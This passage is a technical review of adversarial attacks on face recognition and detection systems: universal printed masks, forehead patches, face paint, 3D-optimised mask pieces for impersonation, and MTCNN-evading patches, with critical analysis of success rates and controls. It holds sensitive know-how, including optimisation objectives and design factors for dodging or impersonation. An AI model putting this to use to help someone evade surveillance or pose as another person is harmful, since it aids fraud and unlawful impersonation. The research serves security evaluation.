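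Real networks do not simply add the parts of a face together, so the model is at most a rough guide, but it can be tested. If a common vector dominates, the network should produce similar vectors for two people in the same mask. In the example with k = 10, Anna and Ben would have a similarity of 100/101, or 0.99, if their own vectors were perpendicular. If the mask instead suppresses identifying features without adding a strong common signal, masked strangers need not match. Zolfi and colleagues compare masked faces only with the wearers' own templates, so their results fit both explanations.

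Sharing a pattern can lower the success rate much more than it did in their test. Half a year earlier, *FACESEC* (2021), a framework for testing the robustness of face recognition, simulated universal masks on systems that pick a name from a fixed list of people. When the smallest groups of photographs shared a pattern, the masks caused a wrong answer in at least 99% of cases on all four systems. For the largest groups, the rate was between 56% and 91%, depending on the system. FaceNet, an older recognition network, was the most vulnerable. Masks still outperformed the other shared designs by a wide margin, probably because they cover more of the face. A universal pair of eyeglass frames, which covers only a thin strip, succeeded in only 8% of cases on an 18-layer ArcFace system.

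*Improved Facial Mask-Based Adversarial Attack for Deep Face Recognition Models* (Wang, 2024) reports a wide gap between shared and tailored patterns. Its "mask" is a region around the facial landmarks where a program alters pixels, not something a person wears. At the largest permitted change per pixel, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 97% to 18% with a separate perturbation for each picture and to 46% with a shared one. Wang applied the same array of pixel changes to different images, whereas Zolfi and colleagues' renderer moves the pattern with the face. That may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

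### The likeness to a male face

The finished patterns resemble the lower half of a face, with something like a mouth and a jaw. Zolfi and colleagues thought the face looked male, even in the pattern computed only from images of women, and suggested that this might indicate a hidden bias in the recognition models.

The researchers based this suggestion on how the pictures looked to them. They report no ratings by independent viewers and no measurement with a gender classifier, and other people may see something else. The Biometric Update article *new adversarial mask designs evade facial recognition systems* compared the same pattern to the lower half of a decorated skull in bright colours.

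People also tend to see ambiguous faces as male. In *Gender perception of pareidolia faces in emergency department patients*, participants called more than 80% of face-like objects male. *Social Perception of Illusory Faces* cites an earlier experiment that found the same tendency. In *Male or Female?*, observers placed two thirds of a set of photographs and digitally morphed faces on the male side of the scale. None of these experiments involved adversarial masks, but they show that a vague, face-like pattern without long hair or other female markers would probably look male to most viewers, whatever the model used to create it had learned.

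The similarity scores also give the idea little support. On average, the control mask showing an ordinary man's lower face disrupted recognition about as much as the one showing a woman's. If the networks responded to maleness itself, the man's face should have had a larger effect, at least on female wearers. The patterns computed from one sex also worked nearly as well on the other.

A proper test would generate patterns from many random starting points and with several networks. People who do not know the patterns' origin, or an independent classifier, would then judge them against scrambled versions with the same colours. Repeating the process on networks trained with different proportions of men and women would show whether the training data are responsible. Even a clear result would show only what the networks respond to, not that they make more mistakes with women than with men. Bias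 in face recognition usually means such a difference in mistakes, which researchers measure by comparing error rates.

### A forehead patch from 2025

Zolfi and colleagues needed access to a network's inner workings to compute their pattern. Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, assume an attacker who can only submit pairs of pictures and read the similarity score. The program starts with a blank patch for the forehead, tries 32 random blurry spots, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and repeats. It occasionally restarts from a blank patch so that a bad early choice does not ruin the result. The whole search takes roughly 10,000 to 20,000 queries to a 100-layer ArcFace network and produces a symmetrical grey pattern.

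Kaznacheev and colleagues count an attack as successful if two pictures of the same person no longer match. They compared their patch with a plain grey rectangle and with a piece of someone else's forehead:

| Network | Grey rectangle | Another person's forehead | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 2.3% | 5.7% | 80.7% |
| FaceNet | 15.9% | 68.2% | 86.4% |
| SphereFace | 29.4% | 58.1% | 98.9% |

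The program used only ArcFace to optimise the patch, so the other two rows measure transfer. The patch succeeds more often on FaceNet and SphereFace than on ArcFace, but these are older networks, and the controls are also far more effective on them. Optimisation adds 75 percentage points over a stranger's forehead on ArcFace and only 18 on FaceNet. Anyone with a photograph of a stranger could therefore achieve most of the success on FaceNet without optimisation.

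Restricting the design raised the success rate. Success on ArcFace fell to 70.1% when the program could use colour and to 65.4% when the patch did not have to be symmetrical. A freer search should find something at least as good if it has enough queries, so the program probably had too few to explore the extra possibilities. Nearly all of the effect came from a strip just above the eyebrows, which a medical-style mask leaves uncovered, so the patch's results are weak evidence of what such a mask can do.

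Kaznacheev and colleagues call their patch universal, but the algorithm they describe lowers the similarity between two photographs of one person, without averaging over different people. They report success rates for many people from a standard collection, but it is unclear from the description whether everyone received the same patch or each person had a new one. Zolfi and colleagues trained and tested their earlier mask on separate groups of people, so their work better supports the claim that a single pattern fits everyone.

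### Face paint and transformer networks

The most extensive recent test of a universal pattern, *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), searches for stripes or chevrons that people can paint on their own faces. The program adjusts only the pattern's colours, width and angle, a handful of numbers compared with the 20,160 for Zolfi and colleagues' mask. During the search, it blends the pattern into each photograph at 40% opacity, so the face remains visible beneath. The researchers computed the patterns using photographs of 1,680 people and, at this stage, evaluated them on the same photographs.

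The experiments covered ten networks, including three that use transformers: SwinFace, TransFace and EdgeFace. A transformer relates distant parts of an image to one another directly, whereas a convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods. The pattern that harmed a network most was often computed on a different network. The best chevrons computed on FaceNet reduced TransFace's accuracy at matching pictures of the same person to 36%, while those computed on TransFace reduced it only to 47%. The search on TransFace had evidently stopped at a mediocre solution, even after ten random starts. A white-box result is therefore an upper limit on an attack's effect only when the optimisation has found a nearly optimal pattern.

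For a more realistic simulation, the researchers had an image generator, GPT-5.2, paint the patterns onto 92 photographs of 32 people. They then painted the most effective pattern on the faces of 20 volunteers. The table gives the accuracy of five of the ten networks, and the average of all ten, at matching pictures of the same person:

| Network | Design | Simulated paint | Real paint |
|---|---|---|---|
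| FaceNet | convolutional | 3.5% | 55.3% |
| IResNet100 | convolutional | 11.7% | 95.0% |
| SwinFace | transformer | 48.7% | 94.1% |
| TransFace | transformer | 49.7% | 90.7% |
| EdgeFace | transformer | 44.2% | 94.4% |
| Average of all ten | | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The computed pattern still had an effect on real faces. The ten networks averaged 99.5% without paint and 94.9% with random stripes or chevrons, and optimising the pattern lowered the average by about another 15 percentage points. The simulation had predicted a far larger drop, and the difference is partly due to the test conditions. The researchers took sharp, evenly lit photographs, photographed each volunteer on a single day, and set each network's threshold on the volunteers' unpainted pictures. The paint noticeably lowered similarity scores, but the unpainted scores had been so high that many still cleared the threshold. In poorer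 footage, the same drop might be enough to prevent a match.

The collapse of the effect on IResNet100 is a reason for caution about simulations in general, because this network has the same depth and basic design as the main one that Zolfi and colleagues attacked. Their mask would not necessarily fail as badly. Their trial with people gave results close to the simulation, and an opaque mask covers the lower face completely, whereas paint leaves the shape of the nose, mouth and chin visible.

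The same difference limits what the paint experiment can show about newer recognition models. All three transformers matched more than 90% of the painted pictures, even though the researchers had computed the pattern on one of them, TransFace. That suggests some resistance, but IResNet100 did equally well, so the transformer design may not be the reason. None of these studies tested a universal printed mask on a transformer. Kaznacheev and colleagues did not test transformers and name them as an open question, and Zolfi and colleagues' nine networks include none. The survey *Face De-Identification*, from July 2026, notes a broader shortage of standard benchmarks for wearable attacks and of comparisons across recognition systems. The 2021 mask's digital results apply only to ResNets of that period until someone tests it, or a new mask computed in the same way, on current networks with a plain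 mask as the control.

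## Simulation experiments with 3D mask shapes and different parts of the face

Printed masks have a fixed shape, so only their colours are computed. For the AT3D pieces of 2023, Yang and colleagues computed the shape as well. Each piece is tailored to one wearer and one victim and is meant to make the system accept the wearer as the victim, while the universal patterns only hide the wearer.

### From a photograph to a printable shape

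Graphics software stores a face as a mesh of small triangles whose corners are called vertices. Each vertex has six numbers, three for its position and three for its colour. Yang and colleagues report 35,709 vertices and 18,368 triangles for the piece that covers the eyes and nose. They cut each piece from a whole face by deleting triangles but keeping the full list of vertices, so many of those vertices probably lie outside the piece. A mesh with that many triangles usually has about 9,000 vertices, which would still leave more than 50,000 numbers to choose.

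AT3D avoids this by searching over the coefficients of a 3D morphable model, which describes every face as an average face plus weighted standard variations:

shape = average shape + B_id α + B_exp β

colour = average colour + B_tex τ

The matrices B hold the standard variations and stay fixed. The search changes only the 224 weights, with 80 in α for the shape of the face, 64 in β for its expression and 80 in τ for its colour. A neural network estimates these weights from a single photograph of a person.

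Suppose three neighbouring points on the bridge of the nose stick out by 20, 22 and 21 mm in the average face, and one coefficient adds 2, 2 and 1 mm to them per unit. Setting it to 1.5 gives 23, 25 and 22.5 mm, which is still a plausible nose shape. A search that moves every vertex separately could arrive at 23, 9 and 31 mm. When Yang and colleagues tried such a search, it produced surfaces that passed through themselves and had stray vertices sticking out.

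To score a set of coefficients, the program builds the piece and draws it as a picture with a renderer that is differentiable, like the drawing steps for the universal mask. The renderer uses the head position and lighting of the wearer's photograph. The program then combines the drawing r with that photograph x_a:

x* = M ⊙ r + (1 − M) ⊙ x_a

M is 1 for pixels that the piece covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A covered pixel therefore comes from the drawing and every other pixel from the photograph. For impersonation, the search looks for the α, β and τ that maximise

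cos(f(x*), f(x_b))

where f is the known recognition model and x_b is a photograph of the victim. The program adjusts α, β and τ in turn for 300 rounds, with a limit on how far they may move.

Unlike the objective for the 2021 universal mask, this formula does not average over people, head positions or lighting, so it does not favour a piece that keeps working when the wearer turns away from the pose in the photograph.

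### Why a smaller search can transfer better

Yang and colleagues compared the two kinds of search on 400 pairs of different people from each of two photo datasets, CelebA-HQ and the lower-quality LFW. They computed eyeglass-shaped pieces using the ArcFace model and submitted the pictures to a commercial recognition service. The coefficient search succeeded for 53.75% of the CelebA-HQ pairs and the free search for 28%. Adding terms that smooth the surface did not improve the free search.

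They attribute the difference to overfitting. With many numbers to adjust, a search can exploit peculiarities of the known model that other models don't share, whereas the morphable model keeps the piece close to a real face. This explanation fits their numbers only partly. An overfitted piece should do very well on ArcFace, but the free search succeeded there in only 63% of cases, compared with 96.5% for the coefficient search, so it apparently failed to find good solutions even for the known model. The flat patches in the same experiment look more like overfitting, with 99% success on ArcFace and 16% on the service.

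Better evidence for the value of face-like patterns comes from Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*. They used StyleGAN2, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. Their program searches over those numbers and cuts a patch in the shape of an eyeglass frame out of the generated picture. They ran it with three versions of the same generator, again with ArcFace as the known model:

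| Generator | Success on ArcFace | Success on CosFace |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26% | 1% |
| Trained on cars | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| Trained on faces | 100% | 58% |

All three searches adjust the same number of values, so the size of the search space cannot explain why the face patches transferred six times as often as the car patches. The difference probably arises because separately trained recognition models respond to similar facial features but differ in how they respond to car parts.

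Xiao and colleagues also varied how far each pixel could change in flat patches made without a generator. As the limit increased, success on models not used to make the patches rose, peaked at about 40 of 255 brightness levels, and then fell. The fall is consistent with overfitting, since a larger limit still permits every pattern that a smaller one does.

A face-like pattern can't make up for an unsuitable substitute model. With FaceNet as the substitute, the generated patches succeeded against CosFace in 24.5% of cases, while ordinary flat patches that started from a picture of the victim succeeded in 33%.

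### Starting from the victim's face

An AT3D search has to begin somewhere, and the starting point makes a large difference. Yang and colleagues compared several, with a ResNet50 as the known model. Success on that model was at least 98.5% for every starting point, but success on the others was not:

| Starting point | ArcFace | MobileFace | CosFace | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 48.25% | 64.75% | 34.00% | 45.25% |
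| Wearer's face | 42.75% | 56.50% | 29.75% | 41.50% |
| Victim's face | 77.75% | 86.25% | 56.00% | 78.50% |
| Victim's face in the wearer's pose | 86.25% | 91.50% | 61.25% | 84.75% |

Starting from the victim roughly doubled the success rates on the service and on two of the three research models. Most of the benefit came from the shape. With the victim's shape and random colours, success on the service was 80.5%.

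Yang and colleagues suggest that the less successful searches got stuck in poor solutions. The limit on how far the coefficients can move may also have contributed, since it may prevent a search that starts from the wearer's face from reaching anything resembling the victim.

The last row of the table is identical to the main results for the eyes-and-nose piece on LFW, so the comparison almost certainly used that setting. In the same setting, a flat patch succeeded in 64% of cases on ArcFace, 95% on MobileFace and 80% on CosFace. An AT3D piece that starts from the wearer's face succeeded less often than the flat patch on all three, but somewhat more often on the commercial service (41.5% against 33.5%). Much of AT3D's advantage therefore depends on its starting point. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the flat patches also started from the victim's face.

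An AT3D piece begins as a copy of part of the victim's face, much like a replica mask. The AT3D experiments don't test that copy without optimisation, which would be the obvious control. Xiao and colleagues ran this control for their flat patches by pasting the victim's eye region, cut to the same eyeglass-frame outline, onto the attacker's photograph. The results below are for CelebA-HQ, with ArcFace as the known model for the computed patches. Face++ and Aliyun are commercial services.

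| Patch | CosFace | FaceNet | Face++ | Aliyun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copy of the victim | 37.00% | 30.00% | 24.25% | 9.00% |
| Optimised, starting from the wearer | 36.75% | 27.25% | 19.00% | 6.50% |
| Optimised, starting from the victim | 49.75% | 34.25% | 25.25% | 7.50% |
| Optimised with the face generator | 58.25% | 46.25% | 34.25% | 17.00% |

Ordinary optimisation from the wearer's face was no better than the plain copy on any of the four systems. Starting from the victim's face helped on the research models but made little difference on the services. The generator added 10 percentage points on Face++ and 8 on Aliyun, although its search started from random numbers instead of the victim's picture. So optimisation can add to what copying achieves, but copying the victim's features accounts for more than half of the best result on each of the four systems. The same may be true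 of AT3D.

### Shape alone and colour alone

Yang and colleagues also let the program change only the shape coefficients or only the colour coefficients. With ArcFace as the known model and CelebA-HQ photographs, the pieces succeeded on the commercial service at these rates:

| Coefficients changed | Eyes | Eyes and nose | Respirator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 47.75% | 84.25% | 39.50% |
| Colour only | 41.50% | 77.50% | 42.50% |
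| Both | 53.75% | 87.00% | 50.25% |

Changing both shape and colour worked best for every outline. Shape contributed more than colour around the eyes and nose, while colour contributed slightly more on the lower face. The lower-face difference is only three percentage points, or 12 of the 400 pairs, and may be due to chance.

The mask in the first row, where only the shape is optimised, presumably keeps the victim's colours, because the standard procedure starts from the victim's shape and colours. The table therefore shows what each kind of optimisation adds to a copy of the victim, and adding the second kind gives a fairly small gain.

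The recognition models in this experiment receive ordinary colour images, which show 3D shape only through shading and outlines. A system with a depth camera also measures shape directly, so shape could matter more there than in this experiment.

### Which part of the face the piece covers

The outline of the piece affects success more than the choice between shape and colour. The next table compares AT3D pieces with the better of two kinds of flat patch in the same outlines, again with ArcFace as the known model and CelebA-HQ photographs:

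| Outline | Type | MobileFace | ResNet50 | CosFace | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 3D | 71.00% | 66.25% | 59.00% | 53.75% |
| Eyes | Flat | 49.00% | 35.75% | 34.50% | 16.25% |
| Eyes and nose | 3D | 95.00% | 93.75% | 82.00% | 87.00% |
| Eyes and nose | Flat | 87.75% | 79.00% | 73.75% | 36.25% |
| Respirator | 3D | 45.50% | 45.00% | 21.75% | 50.25% |
| Respirator | Flat | 26.00% | 24.75% | 29.25% | 8.75% |

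Adding the nose to the eyeglass shape raised the success rate on the service from 53.75% to 87.00%. It also made the piece larger, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the nose from the effect of size.

The respirator shape is more informative because it covers more of the face than the eyeglass shape, yet did worse on every system in the table. The gap on the service is small, at 14 of 400 pairs, but on CosFace the eyeglass shape succeeded almost three times as often. Which features a piece covers therefore matters at least as much as how much of the face it covers. The respirator may do worse because it leaves the wearer's eyes and eyebrows visible, and these still identify the wearer. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, likewise concluded from preliminary experiments that recognition models rely on a small subset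 of facial features to tell two people apart.

Xiao and colleagues found a similar order with flat patches made with their face generator. When the patches were computed on ArcFace, those shaped like an eyeglass frame impersonated the victim in 58% of cases on CosFace and 46% on FaceNet, compared with 48.5% and 30% for those shaped like a respirator.

The eyeglass frame was also better at dodging in most tests. On CosFace it prevented a match in 61% of cases, compared with 39% for the respirator shape. But in two tests with CosFace as the known model, the respirator did slightly better on ArcFace. *FACESEC* had found masks much more effective than eyeglass frames, but it used patterns shared between people and tested systems that choose a name from a fixed list. The best part of the face for dodging therefore seems to depend on the kind of pattern and the system.

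A third comparison uses Face3DAdv, a method that computes only the colours of a patch and keeps the wearer's face shape. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition*, tested it with a hat, a respirator and glasses in a simulation with varying head positions and lighting. When the patches were computed against CosFace and tested on ArcFace, with all conditions varying together, the hat succeeded in about 9% of cases, the respirator in 29%, and the glasses in 31% on the LFW photo collection and 40% on CelebA-HQ. The paper doesn't state which collection the hat and respirator results come from, but the glasses succeeded more often than either of them on both collections.

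The hat's poor result is unsurprising because its patch lies at the edge of the face. The forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues got its effect mainly from a strip just above the eyebrows, much closer to the eyes.

### The tests on CosFace

Yang and colleagues conclude that AT3D transfers better than all the flat and 3D alternatives in most settings. That is accurate, but the exceptions follow a pattern in which the flat respirator succeeds more often on CosFace than the 3D one. This happened when the known model was ArcFace (29.25% against 21.75%), MobileFace (36% against 21.25%) or ResNet50 (36.25% against 20.75%). The gaps were wider on LFW, for example 38% against 11.25% with MobileFace.

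The two sets of results contain 54 comparisons between the 3D piece and this type of flat patch on unfamiliar research models. The 3D piece did better in 37, worse in 16 and equally well in one. Twelve of the 16 worse results were on CosFace, including five with the eyes-and-nose piece, which is otherwise the most successful outline. On the commercial service, the 3D piece did better in all 18 comparisons, usually by a wide margin.

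The paper doesn't explain the CosFace results. CosFace may react to patterns on the lower face that 224 coefficients for plausible faces can't reproduce. The free mesh search gives little support for this, because its respirators did about as badly on CosFace as the coefficient search's when ArcFace was the known model (22.75%). Whatever the cause, an attacker who doesn't know the target model can't assume that a 3D piece will outperform a print. The choice between the two matters most for a mask over the lower face.

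All the success rates on research models depend on fairly permissive thresholds. Xiao and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model the highest accuracy on 6,000 pairs of LFW photographs, and the AT3D tests also used each model's optimal threshold on LFW. A system that unlocks a phone or a door would normally use a stricter one.

Impersonation is also harder when the system searches a list of people. Xiao and colleagues tested their patches on a list of 400 people, where the victim had to be the closest match. Compared with one-to-one checks, success on CosFace fell from 58% to 34% for the eyeglass frame and from 48.5% to 24% for the respirator. Some of the pictures that pass a one-to-one check are probably what Zhou and colleagues call multi-identity samples, and resemble another person on the list, perhaps the wearer, more than they resemble the victim.

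### Head position and lighting

Face3DAdv addresses the main omission in the AT3D objective. The program reconstructs the wearer's face in 3D from one photograph, using a generator based on StyleGAN, and renders it from different angles and in different lighting. It optimises the patch over many of these images at once, and more often selects the conditions in which the patch currently performs badly. The probability of selecting a condition is proportional to e^L, where L is the attack's loss under that condition, a measure of how far the attack is from its goal. A condition with a loss of 2 therefore comes up about 2.7 times as often as one with a loss of 1.

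In a comparison on three models, this selection rule usually raised the success rate by two percentage points or less, and in two cases the rate fell slightly.

For testing, Yang and colleagues simulated 200 wearers who nodded and turned their heads by up to 15 degrees, with light from different sides. This gave 37,600 pictures. The table shows how often the best version of Face3DAdv, in the form of glasses computed on ArcFace, achieved impersonation with CelebA-HQ photographs. The comparison method is Xiao and colleagues' face generator:

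| What varies | Face3DAdv on ArcFace | Face3DAdv on CosFace | Face generator on CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 99.7% | 53.7% | 48.5% |
| Turning left and right | 100.0% | 47.3% | 40.3% |
| Nodding | 93.8% | 34.2% | 30.2% |
| All three | 83.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |

Optimising over different conditions raised the success rate on CosFace by 4 to 7 percentage points, but the conditions themselves made a larger difference. When all of them varied, the success rate was less than half what it was when only the lighting did, even though no head turned by more than 15 degrees. The AT3D success rates in the simulations apparently come from the same photograph and pose used to compute each piece, so they probably overstate how well even a perfectly printed piece would work on a moving head.

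The dodging results from the Face3DAdv simulation need more caution. Glasses from the face generator, computed on ArcFace, prevented a match on CosFace in 95% to 98% of LFW cases, compared with only 48.5% in Xiao and colleagues' own test of the method on LFW. A probable reason is that the simulator redraws the whole face, which can make a person harder to recognise even without glasses. The success of the weakest method in the comparison rose from 65% with nodding alone to 85% when all conditions varied, which fits this explanation. The dodging table has no row for redrawn faces without glasses, so it doesn't show how much the pattern contributed.

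Yang and colleagues checked the simulator with five volunteers, who wore 3D-printed Face3DAdv glasses and tried to pass as one person from LFW. The glasses succeeded on CosFace in 65% of cases with nodding, 69% with turning and 72% with changing light. Glasses from the face generator succeeded in 42%, 54% and 58%. The two methods and the three conditions ranked in the same order as in the simulation, which supports using the simulator to compare designs. Five wearers and one victim are too few to confirm the simulator's absolute success rates.

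Xiao and colleagues' physical trial was even smaller, with one man in front of a camera wearing printed eyeglass frames designed to impersonate three victims. His CosFace similarity scores to them were 0.27, 0.21 and 0.12. These were higher than with ordinary flat patches, but the results don't give the threshold for a match, so we can't tell whether the system would have accepted him as any of the victims.

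### 3D coverings since 2023

The July 2026 survey *Face De-Identification* discusses only AT3D and Face3DAdv under 3D adversarial meshes. It calls Face3DAdv an extension of AT3D, although Face3DAdv appeared a year earlier. It also describes ProjAttacker, a more recent method that uses morphable models. ProjAttacker fits a pattern to the shape of the face but projects it as light instead of printing it.

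According to the survey, restricting the search to face-like patterns has consistently improved both transfer and realism. The CosFace results and the tests with FaceNet as the known model are exceptions. The survey also describes the precision of 3D printing and the way materials reflect light as underdeveloped. The AT3D simulation simplifies lighting and does not model the printer.

The research models in the AT3D and Face3DAdv experiments were several years old in 2023, and none was a transformer or trained specifically for masked faces. A model trained for masked faces may rely more on the eyes when the lower face is covered. That could make a respirator-shaped piece less effective and an eyeglass-shaped one more effective, but none of these experiments tested whether it does.

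## Trials with people wearing printed masks

In the simulations, the universal pattern was drawn on photographs. With a real mask, printing changes the pattern's colours, the material creases when worn, and the camera films it from varying distances and angles. To test whether the pattern still works under these conditions, Zolfi and colleagues had 30 people walk down a corridor past a security camera.

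### The corridor trial

Fifteen men and 15 women each walked along the corridor seven times, once without a mask and once in each of six masks. Four of these were a disposable blue mask, a mask of randomly coloured pixels, a mask showing the lower half of an ordinary man's face, and one showing the lower half of an ordinary woman's. The other two carried the adversarial pattern, one on paper cut to the shape of a mask and the other on a white fabric mask.

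A Dahua network camera filmed the participants. MTCNN, a widely used face detector, found and aligned their faces, which were then turned into embeddings by the same 100-layer ArcFace network that the team had used to compute the pattern. Each participant's template combined two photographs and a copy of each with a standard mask added digitally. The system recognised a person in a frame if the similarity between their embedding and their template exceeded 0.38, the threshold that gave a false acceptance rate of 1%.

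| Worn on the walk | Frames recognised |
|---|---|
| No mask | 74.83% |
| Random pixels | 54.76% |
| Blue mask | 53.04% |
| Man's lower face | 30.85% |
| Woman's lower face | 28.36% |
| Adversarial pattern on fabric | 5.72% |
| Adversarial pattern on paper | 4.61% |

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* swaps the last two figures. The table follows the original paper's order, which fits the team's remark that printing on fabric distorted the colours.

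The system missed the person in a quarter of the corridor frames even without a mask, so faces were clearly harder to recognise there than in the web photographs used in the simulation. The same network recognised 0.4% of the faces with the adversarial pattern in the simulation and 5.72% with the fabric mask in the corridor. The pattern probably lost some of its effect in the real world, because the rate rose even though poorer footage should have lowered it. The loss was much smaller than for the face paint in *Adversarial Camouflage*.

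### Covering, a printed face and optimisation

The recognition rate fell by 69.1 percentage points from no mask to the fabric mask, and comparison with the control masks splits this drop into three roughly equal steps. Covering the lower face with a plain blue mask lowered the rate by 21.8 points. Replacing the blue with an ordinary printed face lowered it by another 23.4 points, averaged over the man's and the woman's face. Replacing the ordinary face with the optimised pattern lowered it by a further 23.9 points.

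In the simulation, optimisation accounted for a larger share of the effect, roughly 0.35 (60%) of the drop in average similarity from about 0.68 to about 0.1. The two results are compatible because a recognition rate can't fall below zero. Once an ordinary printed face has pushed most frames below the threshold, the optimised pattern can only lower the rate through the frames that are still recognised, however far it reduces the similarity. It prevented recognition in about four fifths of those frames. By comparison, the plain blue mask prevented recognition in 29% of the frames recognised without a mask, and the printed faces did so in 44% of the frames recognised with the blue mask.

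The mask of random pixels is a weaker control than it seems, because tiny dots of random colour blur into an even greyish tone from a distance. The camera may therefore have seen something close to a plain mask, which would explain why the system recognised people about as often with this mask as with the blue one. The computed pattern has large, smooth areas of strong colour that remain visible after blurring. A better control would use the same colours in patches of the same size but arrange them without reference to any model. The printed faces partly serve this purpose, since they also have large features, but their colours are natural.

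Each person wore each mask on only one walk, so small differences in the table, such as those between the random and blue masks or between the man's and the woman's face, may be due to chance. The gaps between the groups are too large to be due to chance.

### From frames to people

A surveillance system that raised an alarm after a single matching frame would produce many false alarms. Suppose it compares a stranger with a list of 30 people, with a 1% false acceptance rate per comparison. If the comparisons are independent, the stranger matches at least one person on the list in about 26% of frames (1 − 0.99³⁰). Zolfi and colleagues therefore counted a person as identified only if the system recognised them in at least 7 of 10 consecutive frames.

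Under such a rule, the result depends on both the number of recognised frames and how they are distributed. Suppose Anna's walk produces 100 frames and the system recognises her in 30 of them. The system never identifies her if these are spread evenly, at three in every ten, but it does if they all come in one run, when she is close to the camera and facing it. Runs are likely because neighbouring frames look alike.

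The system recognised people wearing the printed faces in only about 30% of frames. If each frame had an independent 30% chance, only about 1% of ten-frame windows would contain seven or more recognised frames. Yet the system identified at least 25 of the 30 participants in every control condition, including both printed faces. Recognised frames probably came in runs, and a long walk also gives the system many windows in which to identify the wearer.

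With the adversarial fabric mask, the system identified 1 of the 30 people. At a recognition rate of 5.72%, Anna's walk of 100 frames would contain about six recognised frames, too few for an identification even if they were consecutive. The optimised pattern hid 29 people, whereas a mask printed with an ordinary face hid at most five. Optimisation therefore accounted for far more than a third of the effect when measured by people concealed rather than by frames recognised.

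Thirty people are a small sample, and an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. For 1 identification out of 30, the interval runs from about 0.1% to 17%. The upper end is the true rate at which a group of 30 would produce one identification or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰ + 30p(1 − p)²⁹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.17

The lower end of the interval is the rate at which such a group would produce at least one identification 2.5% of the time. The same method gives an interval of 65% to 94% for the lowest result in any control condition, 25 out of 30. Over the long run, the system could plausibly identify one in six people wearing the adversarial mask, well above the 3.34% reported in the paper's abstract. The intervals for the adversarial mask and the controls are still far apart.

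The same people wore all the masks, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than it appears from the two intervals. For each control, the system identified at least 24 people whom it missed in the fabric mask, and missed at most one whom it identified in the fabric mask. If the choice of mask made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a million trials.

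### One network and one corridor

The confidence intervals reflect only chance variation in who took part. The trial used one camera, one corridor, one print and one recognition network, so the intervals don't measure how the results would change with different ones.

The choice of face recognition network matters most. This was a white-box test, and in Help Net Security's *Researchers defeat facial recognition systems with universal face mask*, Alon Zolfi, who led the work, said that different target models lead to different patterns. The team also compared faces cropped from the recorded frames with templates from other networks, and the masks were about as effective against those networks. Since the footage shows real masks on real people, this is better evidence of transfer than a purely digital test. But the other networks were also ResNets, and they received faces that the same detector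 had found and aligned. A commercial system would have its own camera processing, detector, alignment and threshold.

The effect of the threshold is harder to judge. The team chose it using web photographs with digital masks, so the false acceptance rate in the corridor may not have been 1%. A rate of 1% is also fairly permissive. With a stricter threshold, the system would have recognised wearers of the adversarial mask even less often, but it would also have missed more people in ordinary masks, so the pattern's advantage over a plain mask might have shrunk. The templates used only two photographs per person, and an operator with more photographs from several angles could probably recognise people in more frames.

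The figure of 1 in 30 also depends on the seven-in-ten rule. An operator who required only three frames in ten would identify more people in every condition, including some whom the adversarial mask hid in this trial, but would have to investigate more false alarms. The frame rates don't depend on this rule, so they are easier to compare with other studies than that figure is.

### Colour loss on fabric

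A computed pattern consists of exact colour values, but a printer can produce only some of them, and cloth usually takes ink less evenly than paper. Zolfi and colleagues saw the colours change when they printed on fabric, and they attribute the fabric mask's slightly weaker result to this change. The recognition rate was 1.1 percentage points higher with fabric than with paper, or about one more recognised frame in a walk of 100 frames. The fabric mask still achieved 98% of the paper mask's reduction in recognition relative to no mask.

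This small gap may come from differences in how paper and fabric crease and fit rather than from colour, and each person walked only once in each material. Still, the result shows that an attacker need not reproduce the colours precisely, at least with this printer and a model the attacker knows. The random colour changes during the optimisation probably helped. The pattern is less effective against an unfamiliar model, so the same loss of colour could matter more there.

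According to *Face De-Identification*, the sticker method PadvFace simulates colour distortion, bending and changes in lighting. Kaznacheev and colleagues avoid most colour distortion by restricting their forehead patch to shades of grey.

### Patches against the face detector

In *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019) attacked face detection, the step before recognition. They attached black-and-white printed patches to a surgical mask so that the detector, MTCNN, would not find a face at all. Zolfi and colleagues used the same detector in their corridor trial two years later.

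MTCNN looks for faces of different sizes by making a series of smaller copies of the picture. With the usual settings, each copy is 0.709 times as wide and as high as the one before, so it has about half the area. A small network scans every copy with a 12-by-12-pixel window and proposes places that might contain a face. A second network narrows down these proposals, and a third determines each face's final position and locates the eyes, nose and mouth.

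Kaziakhmedov and colleagues attacked only the first network. The later ones examine nothing but its proposals, so a face that it overlooks is lost. Their program placed the patches on photographs with different head positions and brightness and minimised

L = L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + α × TV + β × D

L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how strongly the first network responds to the face in the three copies of the picture that contribute most to detection. TV is the same kind of roughness penalty as in the later mask. D penalizes dark pixels by adding up 1 − p over all pixels, where p is 1 for white and 0 for black. This keeps the patches light so that they look less odd on a surgical mask. The weights α and β set how much appearance counts relative to success.

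The test used videos recorded at close, middle and long range, with the patches either on a surgical mask or directly on the cheeks. The results were averaged over 1,000 frames for each of several step sizes between the copies. In both arrangements, the detector missed the face much more often with the patches than without them.

Frames from the same video are nearly identical, so a thousand of them provide little evidence about how well the attack works on other people. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues note that the patches don't work well on people whose pictures weren't used in the optimisation. They also had full access to the detector. Their experiment shows that a tailored attack on MTCNN can still work when printed, but not that a single design could hide many wearers or that other detectors have the same weakness.

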